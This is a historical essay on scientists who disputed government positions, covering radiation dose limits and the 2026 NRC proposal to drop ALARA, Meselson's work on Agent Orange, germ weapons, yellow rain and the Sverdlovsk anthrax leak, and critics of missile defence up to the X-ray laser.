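The commission mainly replied that nobody received anything like 170 millirem from nuclear power. The limits applied at the boundary of a plant, where a person would get a few millirem a year, and almost everybody lived much further away. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the nuclear plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year. Victor Bond, of the commission's Brookhaven laboratory, said that Gofman and Tamplin had given a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population".

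Gofman and Tamplin had conceded in their first paper that the population was getting nowhere near the permitted dose, but they asked why the government permitted so much. If plants could easily stay far below the limit, lowering it would cost little and would stop doses from rising as the industry grew. The figure of 32,000 deaths was much stronger as a criticism of the limit than as a forecast of what nuclear power would do. Read as a forecast, it was badly misleading, and Gofman encouraged that reading when he accused officials of playing "Russian roulette" with human lives.

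The commission's staff also disputed the risk per rad, arguing that a dose spread over years probably does less harm than the same dose received at once. The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy and Its Impact*, credits Gofman's Senate testimony with prompting the review, although he opposes the no-threshold model that it helped to establish. In 1972 the Academy's committee estimated that the same hypothetical exposure would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, or roughly a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's later figure. But the committee used the same linear method and agreed that the existing guideline was unnecessarily high.

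Current estimates of the risk are closer to Gofman and Tamplin's than the committee's best guess was. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that 25 millirem a year for 70 years would give a person a 0.09 per cent chance of fatal cancer, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). This comes to about 5 deaths for every 10,000 people exposed to one rem. At that rate, 170 millirem a year for the 200 million Americans of 1970 would cause about 17,000 deaths a year, half of Gofman and Tamplin's final estimate.

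### The cuts and the stricter rules

The commissioners decided not to censor the two men. Seaborg argued that other scientists should criticise them, and that firing them would be "very counterproductive". Livermore's managers were less patient. In late 1969 Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to building nuclear plants. The laboratory's director later told Gofman to stop sending libellous letters or leave.

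In July 1970 *The Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. His group's budget had been more than $300,000 a year. Gofman had lost two of his 12, which he did not consider a reprisal. The laboratory replied that its whole budget had shrunk, that seven of Tamplin's people had moved by mutual agreement, and that his work had a low priority. Walker finds this unconvincing, because Tamplin's group suffered far more than others and its priority seems to have fallen only after he began to criticise nuclear power. He concludes that the cuts were retaliatory "in intent and effect". Walker wrote as the official historian of the agency that inherited the commission's regulatory work, and he is otherwise critical of Gofman and Tamplin, so he had little reason to take their side. Gofman left Livermore in 1973 after, by his own account, the commission ended funding for his research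 on chromosomes and cancer.

By then the commission was adopting stricter rules than Gofman and Tamplin had first requested. Its regulatory staff had proposed a modest tightening in July 1968, before the two men said anything about power plants, and by late 1969 wanted cuts of more than tenfold. The biologists attacking Gofman and Tamplin seem not to have known this. In February 1970 the commissioners approved lower numerical limits, but Chet Holifield, who led the Joint Committee, threatened to withdraw his support from the agency. The commissioners abandoned those limits and told plants only to keep releases "as low as practicable".

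Holifield made the same threat in 1971, but this time the commissioners went ahead. They proposed limiting the exposure of a person living at a plant's boundary to about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the formal limit of 500. Officials denied that they were responding to Gofman and Tamplin. Walker thinks the commission would probably not have defied the Joint Committee and much of the industry without pressure from its critics, though it also feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first.

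Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a separate body that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC finalized the new design targets in 1975.

### Mancuso and the Hanford workers

Separating nuclear promotion from regulation did not help Thomas Mancuso, because the agency that ran the weapons plants funded his research. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission had hired Mancuso, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, to find out whether workers at its sites, including the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State, were dying early. A decade later a state health official, Samuel Milham, found an unexpectedly high number of cancer deaths among former Hanford workers. Mancuso's data did not yet show this, and the commission wanted him to say so publicly. He declined because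 cancers can take decades to appear and he thought it was too soon to reassure anyone.

In 1975 officials told Mancuso that his contract would end in 1977. They cited criticism of his work and his approaching retirement, and gave the study to organisations that already worked for the government's nuclear programme. Before he lost access to the records, Mancuso brought in Alice Stewart, the Oxford physician who had linked X-rays in pregnancy to childhood cancer, and the statistician George Kneale. The three reported in 1977 that radiation had caused roughly one in twenty of the cancer deaths among the Hanford men, which implied a risk per rem about ten times the accepted one.

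Other researchers who analysed the Hanford data found excesses of only one or two kinds of cancer and criticised the team's methods. According to Nuclear News, a much larger international study of nuclear workers, including some from Hanford, has since supported a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Mancuso's team was probably right that the workers faced a risk but wrong about its size.

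Dependence on a sponsor explains what happened to Tamplin and Mancuso better than a loyalty test does. The body that paid them stopped paying, and nobody needed to question their allegiance. It could not keep their conclusions out of print, but it controlled the workers' records that other scientists needed to check Mancuso's findings. Outside researchers struggled for years to get those records, until the Energy Department agreed in 1990 to let the health department manage such studies. The St. Louis survey had avoided this problem by collecting its own evidence from families.

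Funding does not explain every rejection, however. Rotblat had no stake in the commission's programme when he dismissed Sternglass's figures. The commission's own regulators, who depended on it as much as anyone, wanted stricter limits than Gofman and Tamplin did.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The rule to keep releases "as low as practicable" became a general requirement to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. For about fifty years, nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories had to stay below fixed dose limits and reduce doses further where reasonable.

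In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, partly on the grounds that small doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported using this claimed benefit as a basis for regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA, which according to the order "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The Energy Department soon removed ALARA from the rules for its own reactors without a public rulemaking.

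The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, departed from the scientific position that the president's order had suggested. It kept the linear model, having found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also declined to set a dose below which cancer risk is zero, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded any such threshold could not be higher than 1 rem, compared with the 5 rem that workers may receive each year.

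The NRC proposed to drop ALARA anyway. Facilities would take set precautions as doses rose towards the limits, and could skip further reductions that cost too much, for example more than $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people). By the NRC's own estimate of risk, that threshold is equivalent to about $10 million for each fatal cancer prevented. The main dose limits would stay, but a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average remained below it. The level at which a plant must consider reducing its radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

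Supporters of the change say that regulators and companies overlook the word "reasonably" in "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argues that plants often keep reducing tiny doses with no sensible stopping point, and spend more than the benefit justifies. If this makes nuclear power too expensive, the public may lose more than it gains. According to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that people had "consistently misinterpreted" a sound principle.

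Opponents reply that the NRC's proposal is inconsistent with the science the agency still accepts. If every dose carries some risk, staying under a limit does not make a worker safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) describes the proposal as a concession to political pressure that would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the graded approach but does not see how the NRC can let workers exceed the annual limit without tracking their lifetime dose.

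The two sides are partly repeating the 1970 argument about permitted and actual doses. The NRC says existing plants could keep operating as they do now, so doses need not rise. Its critics focus on what the rule would allow. Nobody can tell from the rule's text whether doses would rise, because that depends on whether companies use the new freedom.

The NRC also uses the national interest to justify acting quickly. In its proposal, it cites a declared energy emergency and global competition in artificial intelligence, which needs a great deal of electricity, and says that these "demand urgent action". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) told state radiation officials in a letter that its rules now go through the review that applies to other executive agencies, so "how and when" it consults people has changed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening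 radiation regulations* (2026), Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois, called the public comment "sparse and rushed" and argues that weaker rules without new evidence will not speed up nuclear development.

The NRC's own figures partly support her. The agency expects the changes to save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year, which Bahadori calls "quite small" and which higher pay for more exposed workers could cancel out. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Nieh expects the main benefit to go to companies designing new reactors, which could move faster with clearer rules. Nieh may be right, and the estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify. But savings of this size are weak evidence that ALARA was holding back a fourfold expansion of nuclear power.

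## Herbicides, germ weapons and yellow rain, 1964 to 1994

St. Louis families donated their children's baby teeth, which let scientists measure fallout without the government's help. Critics of chemical and biological weapons could rarely work so independently, because their evidence was in a war zone, a refugee camp or a closed Soviet city, and a government usually decided who could go there.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for showing how DNA copies itself, argued with governments about such evidence for thirty years. He helped end two American weapons programmes and discredit an American accusation against the Soviet Union, but for years he also gave credence to a false Soviet story about anthrax.

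Meselson came to the subject by chance. In the summer of 1963 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. His report sharply criticised American policy. According to Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the agency seems to have filed it and forgotten it. Meselson had used a great deal of secret information to give the report authority, but he came to think this had weakened it because fewer people could read it.

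### Herbicides in Vietnam

President Kennedy approved the use of herbicides in Vietnam in November 1961, on a small scale and under tight control from Washington. The controls loosened as the war grew. Meselson (2017), in *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon*, puts the total sprayed at about 73 million litres over 26,000 square kilometres, or 15 per cent of South Vietnam. Most of the sprayed land was forest, which the military wanted to strip of cover, and about a tenth was cropland.

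Arthur Galston, a plant biologist at Yale, was one of the first scientists to object to the spraying. In 1966 he and other botanists wrote to President Johnson about the likely harm to people and land, and he later popularised the word "ecocide" for the damage. Also in 1966, Meselson and his Harvard colleague John Edsall began a petition for a top-level review of chemical and biological weapons and an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam. They approached prominent moderates first, expecting more liberal scientists to follow. About 5,000 scientists had signed by February 1967, when the organisers took the petition to the White House, but Johnson seems to have ignored it.

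Officials already had their own evidence against destroying crops. A 1967 study based on some 2,400 interviews found that the programme had not seriously reduced the Viet Cong's food and might be counterproductive, because peasants went hungry instead. The next year, a review for the American ambassador, Ellsworth Bunker, estimated that civilians had grown 90 per cent of the crops destroyed in 1967. The spraying continued, so officials were overruling or neglecting their own researchers as well as outsiders.

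The government acted because of a laboratory study it had commissioned. The study found that 2,4,5-T, one of the two herbicides in Agent Orange, caused deformities and deaths among the young of mice and rats. It was more than a year old when Meselson obtained an advance copy in the autumn of 1969. He and two colleagues took it to President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge. While Meselson was still in the room, DuBridge telephoned the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, and the two agreed to restrict the chemical. The White House announced the restriction that day.

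Dow Chemical, a manufacturer of the herbicide, then told DuBridge that the likely cause was an impurity, dioxin, rather than the herbicide itself. The objection was fair, since the tested sample had contained a lot of dioxin. But a much purer sample still caused birth defects in mice, and in April 1970 Packard cancelled all use of Agent Orange in Vietnam. Large-scale defoliation stopped the following month.

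Crop destruction continued, with strong support from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That August the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent a small commission to Vietnam. The Harvard Crimson's *Herbicides in Vietnam* lists Meselson's companions as a botanist, a surgeon and a graduate student. They depended on the Army to show them what it had sprayed. An officer took Meselson and the surgeon, John Constable, over a valley of browned rice fields by helicopter and gave three reasons for thinking that the enemy farmed it:

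- The fields produced far more than the valley's few inhabitants could need.
- Farmers had recently planted much new land.
- Some fields were terraced, which he said was a Vietnamese practice that the local Montagnard people did not follow.

After returning home, the two men compared their photographs with Air Force pictures from 1965 and read the Army's handbook on the Montagnards. This evidence contradicted all three reasons. Their photographs showed many small houses, and Primack and von Hippel report that the Army later put the valley's civilian population at 17,000, although its officials had originally told the commission that nobody lived there.

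Meselson and Constable sent their findings to Bunker and to General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, on 12 November. Bunker and Abrams ordered a review that month and told Washington on 9 December that they had decided to phase out crop destruction. Nixon announced a rapid end to the herbicide programme on 26 December, the day the commission presented its findings in Chicago. The last crop mission flew on 7 January 1971.

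Nixon made his decision before the commission published its report, so The Spectator was wrong to call it a direct result of the report, although the private letter may have helped. According to Meselson, General Abrams had told him in September that the programme was "shit" and that it continued because Washington wanted it. The commission probably gave Abrams, who already disliked the programme, a good reason to stop it.

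A 1972 study by the Army's own engineers supported the critics on crop destruction, concluding that it had at most "harassed the enemy". The study also found that defoliation had sometimes been useful, especially around bases.

The effect on people's health was harder to establish, partly because nobody could measure their exposure. Existing tests could miss dioxin in food at ten times the concentration lethal to a guinea pig, and neither the regulators nor the manufacturers seemed keen to improve them. Meselson and a student, Robert Baughman, spent about two years developing a test some 10,000 times as sensitive. With it, they found dioxin in frozen fish the commission had brought home.

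### Giving up germ weapons

During his summer in Washington, Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological warfare research in Maryland. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that an officer there justified work on anthrax by saying it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best argument against the work. The United States, unlike most countries, could afford a nuclear arsenal, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap way to kill a city's population. Like the Franck committee in 1945, he was disputing what the national interest required.

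Meselson had no way to put this to a president until Nixon made Henry Kissinger his national security adviser. The two men had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and eaten lunch in the same kitchen. While both were getting divorced, they had complained to each other about how cold Harvard was. Kissinger ran into Meselson at Boston airport and asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

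Meanwhile, the Army had made the subject a public embarrassment. In March 1968 nerve gas from a test in Utah drifted off the range, and more than 6,000 sheep died. The Army at first denied any testing and took fourteen months to admit what had happened. By February 1969 two television networks had broadcast documentaries on chemical and biological weapons.

Documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April because he expected more criticism. The president's science advisers recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. By November Laird himself wanted to keep only research for defence and for guarding against surprises from rivals. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, but he promised only not to be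 the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, and the Army kept its nerve gas.

Nixon's defence secretary and the scientists wanted much the same thing on germ weapons. Nearly twenty years earlier, in January 1950, the defence secretary had sent the military's case for the hydrogen bomb straight to Truman, bypassing the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed the bomb. Germ weapons were slow to act, of little use in battle, and unnecessary as a deterrent for a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon could also give them up without disowning a policy of his own, because the programme had grown under Kennedy and Johnson. Meselson's friendship with Kissinger got his papers read, but it is hard to believe he would have prevailed if the Pentagon had thought the weapons valuable.

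Meselson may have had more influence over the policy on toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes synthesize. Nixon's announcement had not settled whether toxins counted as biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option open, the State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, and Kissinger proposed renouncing only those taken from living things. In February 1970 Nixon chose the State Department's position, which was also Meselson's. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the only part of his paper that mattered to Nixon was a section on the president's credibility, which quoted a newspaper editorial.

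Statecraft concludes that Nixon ended toxin research because of one man, Meselson. That conclusion rests largely on Meselson's recollection, at 94, of what Kissinger had told him. In the same interview he placed Ronald Reagan in a missile defence debate from Nixon's first year, which raises doubts about his memory. Still, a surviving copy of the paper carries an assistant's notes, so someone in Kissinger's office did read it.

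American restraint did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building a biological weapons programme of unmatched size, despite signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. A warning in 1969 that a rival would go ahead regardless would have been correct. But the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, and it is not known to have suffered from lacking germ weapons. Wampler adds that the Soviets suspected the Americans had never really stopped. They had some grounds for this, because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock in defiance of Nixon's order, and the treaty allowed defensive research, on which American spending rose steeply after 2001.

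### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of using toxins in Laos and Cambodia. The alleged victims were mainly Hmong villagers in Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, and Khmer Rouge soldiers in Cambodia. Two official reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft like rain, and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce, in some of these samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

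Meselson and Robinson (2008) give the fullest account of the inquiry in *The Yellow Rain Affair*. Both took part in the dispute, on the same side, but they rely heavily on the government's own telegrams and test results, which they and others obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries went on to examine a hundred or more samples, and all of them were mostly pollen too. American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the toxin and keep it in the body, and one intelligence analyst called it a "clever, clever mixture".

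Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found evidence against this theory. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same blend, even on a single leaf, which would be very unlikely if the spots had come from a Soviet weapons factory. When Meselson's group described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, he said that they were bee droppings. Tests later showed that the pollen grains were empty shells. According to Distillations, this is because bees digest the protein inside a grain but not the husk.

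In March 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand to find out whether Asian honeybees defecated in large groups, in showers that villagers could mistake for spraying. A newspaper report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a five-minute shower that left about 200 spots on each square metre of their clothes and Land Rover. The bees flew so high that people below could barely see them. Chinese scientists had already described the same thing in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province feared that aircraft were dropping poison on them.

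This explained the spots but not the toxins, and the government's evidence for the toxins came almost entirely from the Minnesota laboratory. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 samples from the alleged attack sites and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and the Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The Army and Porton Down both tested portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported the highest level, and neither could confirm the result, although they should easily have detected that amount.

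Army medical intelligence argued that the toxins had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them. Meselson and Robinson answer that the pure toxins are stable and that no experiment seems to have shown them decaying in storage. They suspect contamination, because the Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same substances for years. The blood results are also in doubt because refugees gave samples weeks after the alleged attacks, and experiments on monkeys showed that the traces become undetectable within hours.

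A 1987 military intelligence report did the most damage to the allegations. It recorded that the laboratory had found the toxins in 24 of 146 people tested as controls, or about 16 per cent. The laboratory had reported them in nearly 40 per cent of samples from alleged victims, so the figures alone do not show that every positive result was false. But the report concluded that the blood and urine samples could not be used as evidence of toxin warfare.

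Expectations may have affected the scientists as well as the officials. Chester Mirocha, who led the Minnesota work, opened a 1982 article by stating that chemical or biological warfare had killed 75,000 to 100,000 people. Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues asked what data justified this claim, since doctors had not clearly confirmed any victims and nobody had recovered a chemical munition.

A joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked the refugees' accounts from 1983 to 1986. Earlier interviewers had asked leading questions, and one Army team had spoken only to people who said they had witnessed attacks. When the joint team returned to a man who had claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes", he said that others had told him about them. A former resistance leader had spent eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly took place, and had seen none.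 In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion.

The government never published that finding or withdrew the charge. Two secretaries of state had made the accusation in public, while their own investigators' doubts stayed in classified telegrams.

Some Hmong survivors and scholars reject the bee explanation and resent how outsiders have treated their testimony. The evidence undermines the claim that the yellow spots were a weapon, but it does not show that the refugees lied. Aircraft and artillery did attack them, possibly with tear gas among other weapons, and many people fell ill and died.

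Meselson could test that claim because no government had all the samples. Refugees and soldiers had given spotted leaves to officials from seven countries, and Australian and Canadian government scientists passed some on to him. Without those samples, he would have had to dispute a laboratory result that nobody outside the American government could check.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union controlled the evidence much more tightly in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals where anthrax killed at least 66 people in the spring of 1979. When the news reached the West, American intelligence agencies concluded that a military laboratory called Compound 19 had accidentally released the bacteria. They had émigrés' reports, satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited. The Soviet government said people had eaten infected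 meat. If the Americans were right, the Soviet Union had probably broken the 1972 treaty.

The CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence, and he was not convinced. He distrusted the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had said (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). An American professor who was living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

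Meselson discussed the outbreak with health officials in Moscow in 1986. He told American officials afterwards that the Soviet account was not yet satisfactory but "seemed to hang together", and they complained that he had not pursued the tough questions. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet physicians to present their case in the United States. They described 96 patients and said that 79 had caught the disease from meat and 17 through the skin. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

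His mistake was understandable. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Many specialists thought inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within days, yet people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for weeks. This puzzled the American analysts too, and they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the leak. Wampler and Blanton also suggest that the failure of the yellow rain charge made Meselson more sceptical of the agencies behind it.

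But the physicians he heard in 1988 came from a state that had closed the city to foreign investigators and whose secret police, the KGB, had confiscated the hospital records. He seems to have demanded stronger evidence for the American accusation than for the Soviet denial. Still, he kept asking to visit the city and never treated the physicians' presentation as conclusive.

The site opened only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Meselson arrived with a team the next month and returned in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team worked around the missing hospital records by using names on gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list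 of the dead that officials had drawn up to compensate families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives to learn where the victims had been before they fell ill.

The team mapped 66 patients, including some survivors. Sixty of them had lived, worked or trained in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five men among the sixty lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes next to the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Infected meat would not have produced cases along the path of the wind. Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to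 The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

American intelligence had correctly identified the cause but was wrong about much else, including its reports of an explosion, as many as 2,000 deaths and a second wave of infection from meat. The two sides still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped, which mattered because a small leak could have come from defensive research. Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a senior official in the Soviet programme, supported the American view that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

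The Soviet military also did not tell the city's health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that the authorities might have saved more people if they had known.

Meselson was right about yellow rain and wrong about Sverdlovsk, and the intelligence agencies were the reverse, so neither's reputation was a good guide to the truth in these disputes. His errors and his dissent did him little harm. State Department, Pentagon and CIA officials were still meeting him in 1986, after he had spent three years attacking their case on yellow rain. Unlike Oppenheimer, he had no hostile official who could make an example of him, and unlike Tamplin, he did not work for the people he criticised.

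Russia's military never accepted the findings on Sverdlovsk. In 1998 a general who had worked at Compound 19 still denied that the compound had caused the deaths, and said his own computer analysis favoured sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute. By then Meselson's team had published the data on each patient, so other scientists could judge the cause for themselves.

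## Missile defence, 1968 to 2026

Unlike Meselson's team, critics of missile defence have not always been able to publish their evidence. Their main objection, that cheap decoys can defeat an interceptor, needs only basic physics. But in the 1980s a government laboratory promoted a laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and the evidence about it came from secret underground tests.

The United States has worked on defences against long-range missiles since the 1950s. It has spent more than $400 billion on them and has yet to prove that any would work in a real attack, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025).

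### The decoy problem

In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe set out the case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. A long-range missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon will travel alongside the warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only in the last ten seconds or so, when an interceptor can protect just the area around its base.

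The defender therefore has to shoot at everything that might be a warhead. The current American system has 44 interceptors, and the Society expects operators to fire four or five at each suspicious object. At four each, defending against a single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use all 44.

Supporters of a defence against China replied that the Chinese had no long-range missiles yet and could hardly put sophisticated decoys on their first ones. Bethe answered in Time's *The ABM* that China would probably design its missiles to counter whatever defence the Americans built.

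### How officials used their experts

Garwin and Bethe published their article after scientists had argued their case privately and lost. In *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, Garwin calls it a public summary of work they had done for panels of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Eisenhower had brought the committee of outside scientists into the White House in 1957, partly as a check on self-serving advice from government agencies. He and Kennedy both followed its advice not to deploy a missile defence.

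In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took the present and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All of them except John Foster, the Pentagon's research director at the time, argued against deploying a missile defence system, but they did not persuade Johnson. That September Richard Nixon threatened to make missile defence an election issue, and four days later McNamara announced Sentinel, a "light" system to defend against China. Primack and von Hippel, in *Advice and Dissent*, call it a "Republican-oriented system". McNamara quoted the scientists' opposition to a larger system against the Soviet Union, but left out that all of them except Foster opposed Sentinel too.

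Other opponents of Sentinel cared less about decoys than about where the missiles would go. One of them, Mack, at the University of Washington, wrote to newspapers and city officials to find out where the Army planned to put them. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, at least seven of the first ten proposed sites were very close to population centres. In March 1969 Nixon announced his own version, Safeguard, which moved the missiles away from the cities and was meant mainly to protect American missile silos.

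Nixon's officials then claimed more scientific support for Safeguard than they had:

- The deputy defence secretary, David Packard, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside expert he had talked to. Two days later Panofsky told senators that they had met by chance at an airport and spoken for half an hour. He called the decision unwise.
- The Pentagon listed the President's Science Advisory Committee among those it had consulted, but the consultation took place three days after Nixon's announcement. Nearly all the members thought Safeguard senseless, and the administration asked them to keep this to themselves. It did offer the Senate one member, Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to support a very limited deployment.
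- In 1970 Foster told senators that a confidential report by a mixed group of scientists had found that the equipment would "do the job". Two of the group, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that it had reached no such conclusion. Goldberger called Safeguard "spherically senseless", because it made no sense from any angle.

Foster benefited from one-sided secrecy, since he could describe the report favourably and the senators could not read it. His claim failed because two of its authors were willing to contradict him and a Senate subcommittee wanted to hear them. The report, which the Pentagon released a month after they testified, concluded that the country could devise a more cost-effective defence of the silos.

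The scientists did not stop Safeguard, which survived in the Senate in 1969 on the vice-president's casting vote. They had more success with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small defences so that neither would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's. It is hard to say how much they contributed to the treaty. Nixon had already accepted their main strategic point in 1969, when he said that trying to protect the whole population against a Soviet attack would start an arms race the country could not win. But the advisers had been making that argument inside the government for years, and the public fight made it harder to gain support for a larger system.

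### The end of the President's committee

Nixon abolished the Science Advisory Committee in early 1973. Guyford Stever, who took over some of its work as director of the National Science Foundation, recalls in *In War and Peace* (2002) that the members found out at a meeting on how to improve their relations with the president.

According to Stever, the immediate reason was that current and former members had publicly attacked Nixon's projects, first a supersonic airliner and then Safeguard. Garwin had written a report on the airliner for Nixon in 1969 and later testified about it to Congress. A president has some grounds for complaint when people who advise him in confidence campaign against him in public, but Nixon's officials had weakened that complaint by misreporting what the advisers thought.

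Stever considers it simplistic to blame the missile dispute alone. The committee had been strongest on defence, but the National Security Council had taken over much of that work since Kennedy's time. The committee had moved on to subjects like car emissions, where physicists had less authority, and the Vietnam War had further damaged relations. Even so, the reorganisation sent its remaining defence role to the National Security Council and the Pentagon, one of the agencies whose advice the committee had been meant to check.

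When George W. Bush took office in 2001, Garwin chaired a board that advised the State Department on arms control. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists that the new administration dismissed all the board's members. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### The X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Livermore, the California weapons laboratory where Gofman and Tamplin had worked, was already studying one of the weapons that scientists proposed for the shield. In this design, a nuclear bomb would explode in space, and its radiation would make metal rods emit intense beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Each beam could, in theory, destroy a missile thousands of kilometres away. An account reposted on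 a rocketry forum, *SDI Program Nuclear Warhead Pumped X-ray Laser*, dates the first successful test of the principle to November 1980.

Edward Teller, who had helped to found Livermore, promoted the laser directly to senior officials. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the research, thought he was exaggerating. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, later pieced together what each man had written. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) gives the sequence:

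1. On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a reply saying that the agreement was only qualitative and that the physics still needed critical experiments. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it.
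2. On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one module the size of "an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it.
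3. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA, William Casey, using test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey.

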